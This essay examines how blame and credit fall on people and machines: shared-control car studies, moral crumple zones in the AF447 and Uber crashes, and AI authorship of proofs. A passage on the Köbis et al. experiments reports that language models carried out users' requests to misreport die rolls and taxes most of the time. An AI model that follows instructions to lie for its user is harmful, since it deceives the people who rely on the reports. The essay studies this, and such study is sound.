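Most real systems have a person nearby, and this affects how people judge the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about a car with a main driver and a standby driver who can take over, each of which could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in.

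In the first study, 786 people rated each driver on a 100-point scale that combined blame for the death with having caused it. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver scored about 64 points higher than the other, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. When both made a mistake, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine.

Participants also blamed the machine less when its partner was human. A machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 68 if its standby driver was another machine but 57 if the standby driver was a person, although it behaved the same way in both cases. Some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, with similar results. A human standby driver therefore reduced the blame on the manufacturer too, even without the company calling its car an agent.

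Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries in crashes, because people blamed the crashes on bad driving. Manufacturers did not have to design cars that protected their occupants until regulation required it.

However, the extra blame placed on the human shrank as the studies became more realistic. It was about 11 points on a 100-point scale when 375 people read mock newspaper articles, and under 3 points when 2,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, did the same. Still, 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more. But a 3-point difference might have little effect on a jury after a week of evidence.

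It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may want someone at the company punished, or may mean only that the car caused the death, as one might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. If participants have the company in mind, a high blame score for the car does not show that the company has escaped blame.

### The moral crumple zone

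Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a modern car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong thing to do in a stall. The plane tilted so far that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so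 neither could feel the other steering the opposite way.

French investigators listed the crew's mistakes, the design of the warnings and the pilots' training among the causes of the crash. American news reports concentrated on the mistakes and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Decades earlier, an aviation expert had promised that an Airbus computer would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". So people credited the automation for safe flights but still blamed the pilots for a crash.

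When a self-driving car kills someone, the person supervising it can be prosecuted while the company that developed it is not. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road. But her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and decades of research have shown that people are bad at staying alert in that role.

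These cases suggest that the instrument view doesn't ensure that the right people are held responsible. Moral responsibility stayed with people rather than the autopilots, as the view requires, but much of it went to people who had less control than the designers and managers. Calling a machine a tool can even encourage this, because when a tool works as specified, people naturally suspect whoever was using it. Elish notes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

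The instrument view does not have to lead to this mistake, since people can also blame whoever made the tool, as they did with the Therac-25 radiation machine. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents. She picked her cases to explain the idea of moral crumple zones, so they don't show how often these occur. The shared-control experiments are a better guide, and they suggest a consistent tendency that may be quite small.

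### Cheating by turning a dial

These experiments all examine how onlookers assign blame. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report for them, which they could influence in one of three ways. A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

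| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose the examples the program learned from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the program something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, the participant only had to express an interest in profit and let the program work out how to lie. The hotel manager who demanded towels for £18,000 was much like a participant using the dial, but may not have expected any lying.

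The 15% figure is partly a result of counting anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as a cheater. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the amounts reported. They think vague instructions let people avoid feeling dishonest, which is plausible, although their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and participants asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the person. When Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants wanted people to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. So the way people gave instructions mattered much more than who received them. The researchers did not test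 using a dial to instruct a human employee, though a boss who sets a sales target can be just as vague.

Humans and AI models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents told to be completely dishonest complied only about 25–40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In the tax game, the four models complied about 60% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most in both games. With a general reminder about honesty, every model except GPT-4 still cheated most of the time in the die game. In the tax game, a reminder at the end of the instructions made every model except Llama 3.3 mostly honest.

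All four models are now old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current AI agents. The comparison still shows a drawback of good instruments. Employees who refuse to lie help stop dishonest managers, and a machine that does whatever its user wants removes that obstacle. This is a reason to hold the user more responsible, since nobody else in the chain had a chance to object, or to hold the developer responsible for not training the model to refuse.

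Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation when people delegate to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People also don't seem to resent delegation itself. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants were about as generous when a partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had been randomly assigned to decide. In the study by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of those who had both delegated the task and done it themselves said they would rather do it themselves next time.

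### Who signs a proof?

Credit raises the same questions as blame. In 2017–18, Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen asked people who the author of a computer-generated text is, and they repeated the survey in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. Answers had changed only slightly, and people still thought of authorship as human, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026).

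Mathematicians have to decide who counts as an author, because AI systems now find proofs that people want to publish. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities wrote the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. Universiteit Leiden (2026) presents the declaration as a response to questions about who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for correct results.

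Naming an AI model as an author would give it credit but would not make it answerable for mistakes. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers and has since retracted some of them because of errors. A company can retract a paper and explain itself to anyone who relied on it. If a paper named only a model as its author and turned out to be wrong, readers would expect the company behind the model to correct it. A company could therefore credit its model as the author and still hold that people answer for what the model does. It would also have a commercial reason to give the model credit, much as Christie's did when it advertised a portrait by an algorithm.

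Some mathematicians refused to sign the Declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the Declaration's position as a political statement and does not claim that it follows from the concept of an author. That seems right, because mathematicians are choosing a rule about who may be named as an author, as US patent law has done for inventors. They could choose it for the sake of students and careers even if they thought Claude was an agent. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman doubts that the old culture can survive and would prefer new ways of recognising what people contribute.

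OpenAI has acknowledged that both authorship and responsibility for the correctness of AI-assisted results are open problems, according to 24tv.ua's *Искусственный интеллект навсегда изменил математику* (2026). Responsibility for correctness may be the harder problem. On November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. At roughly 250,000 pages, it would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Whoever signs such a proof can promise to correct any mistakes, but cannot truthfully claim to have checked every step personally, which is what readers have usually taken a mathematician's signature to mean.
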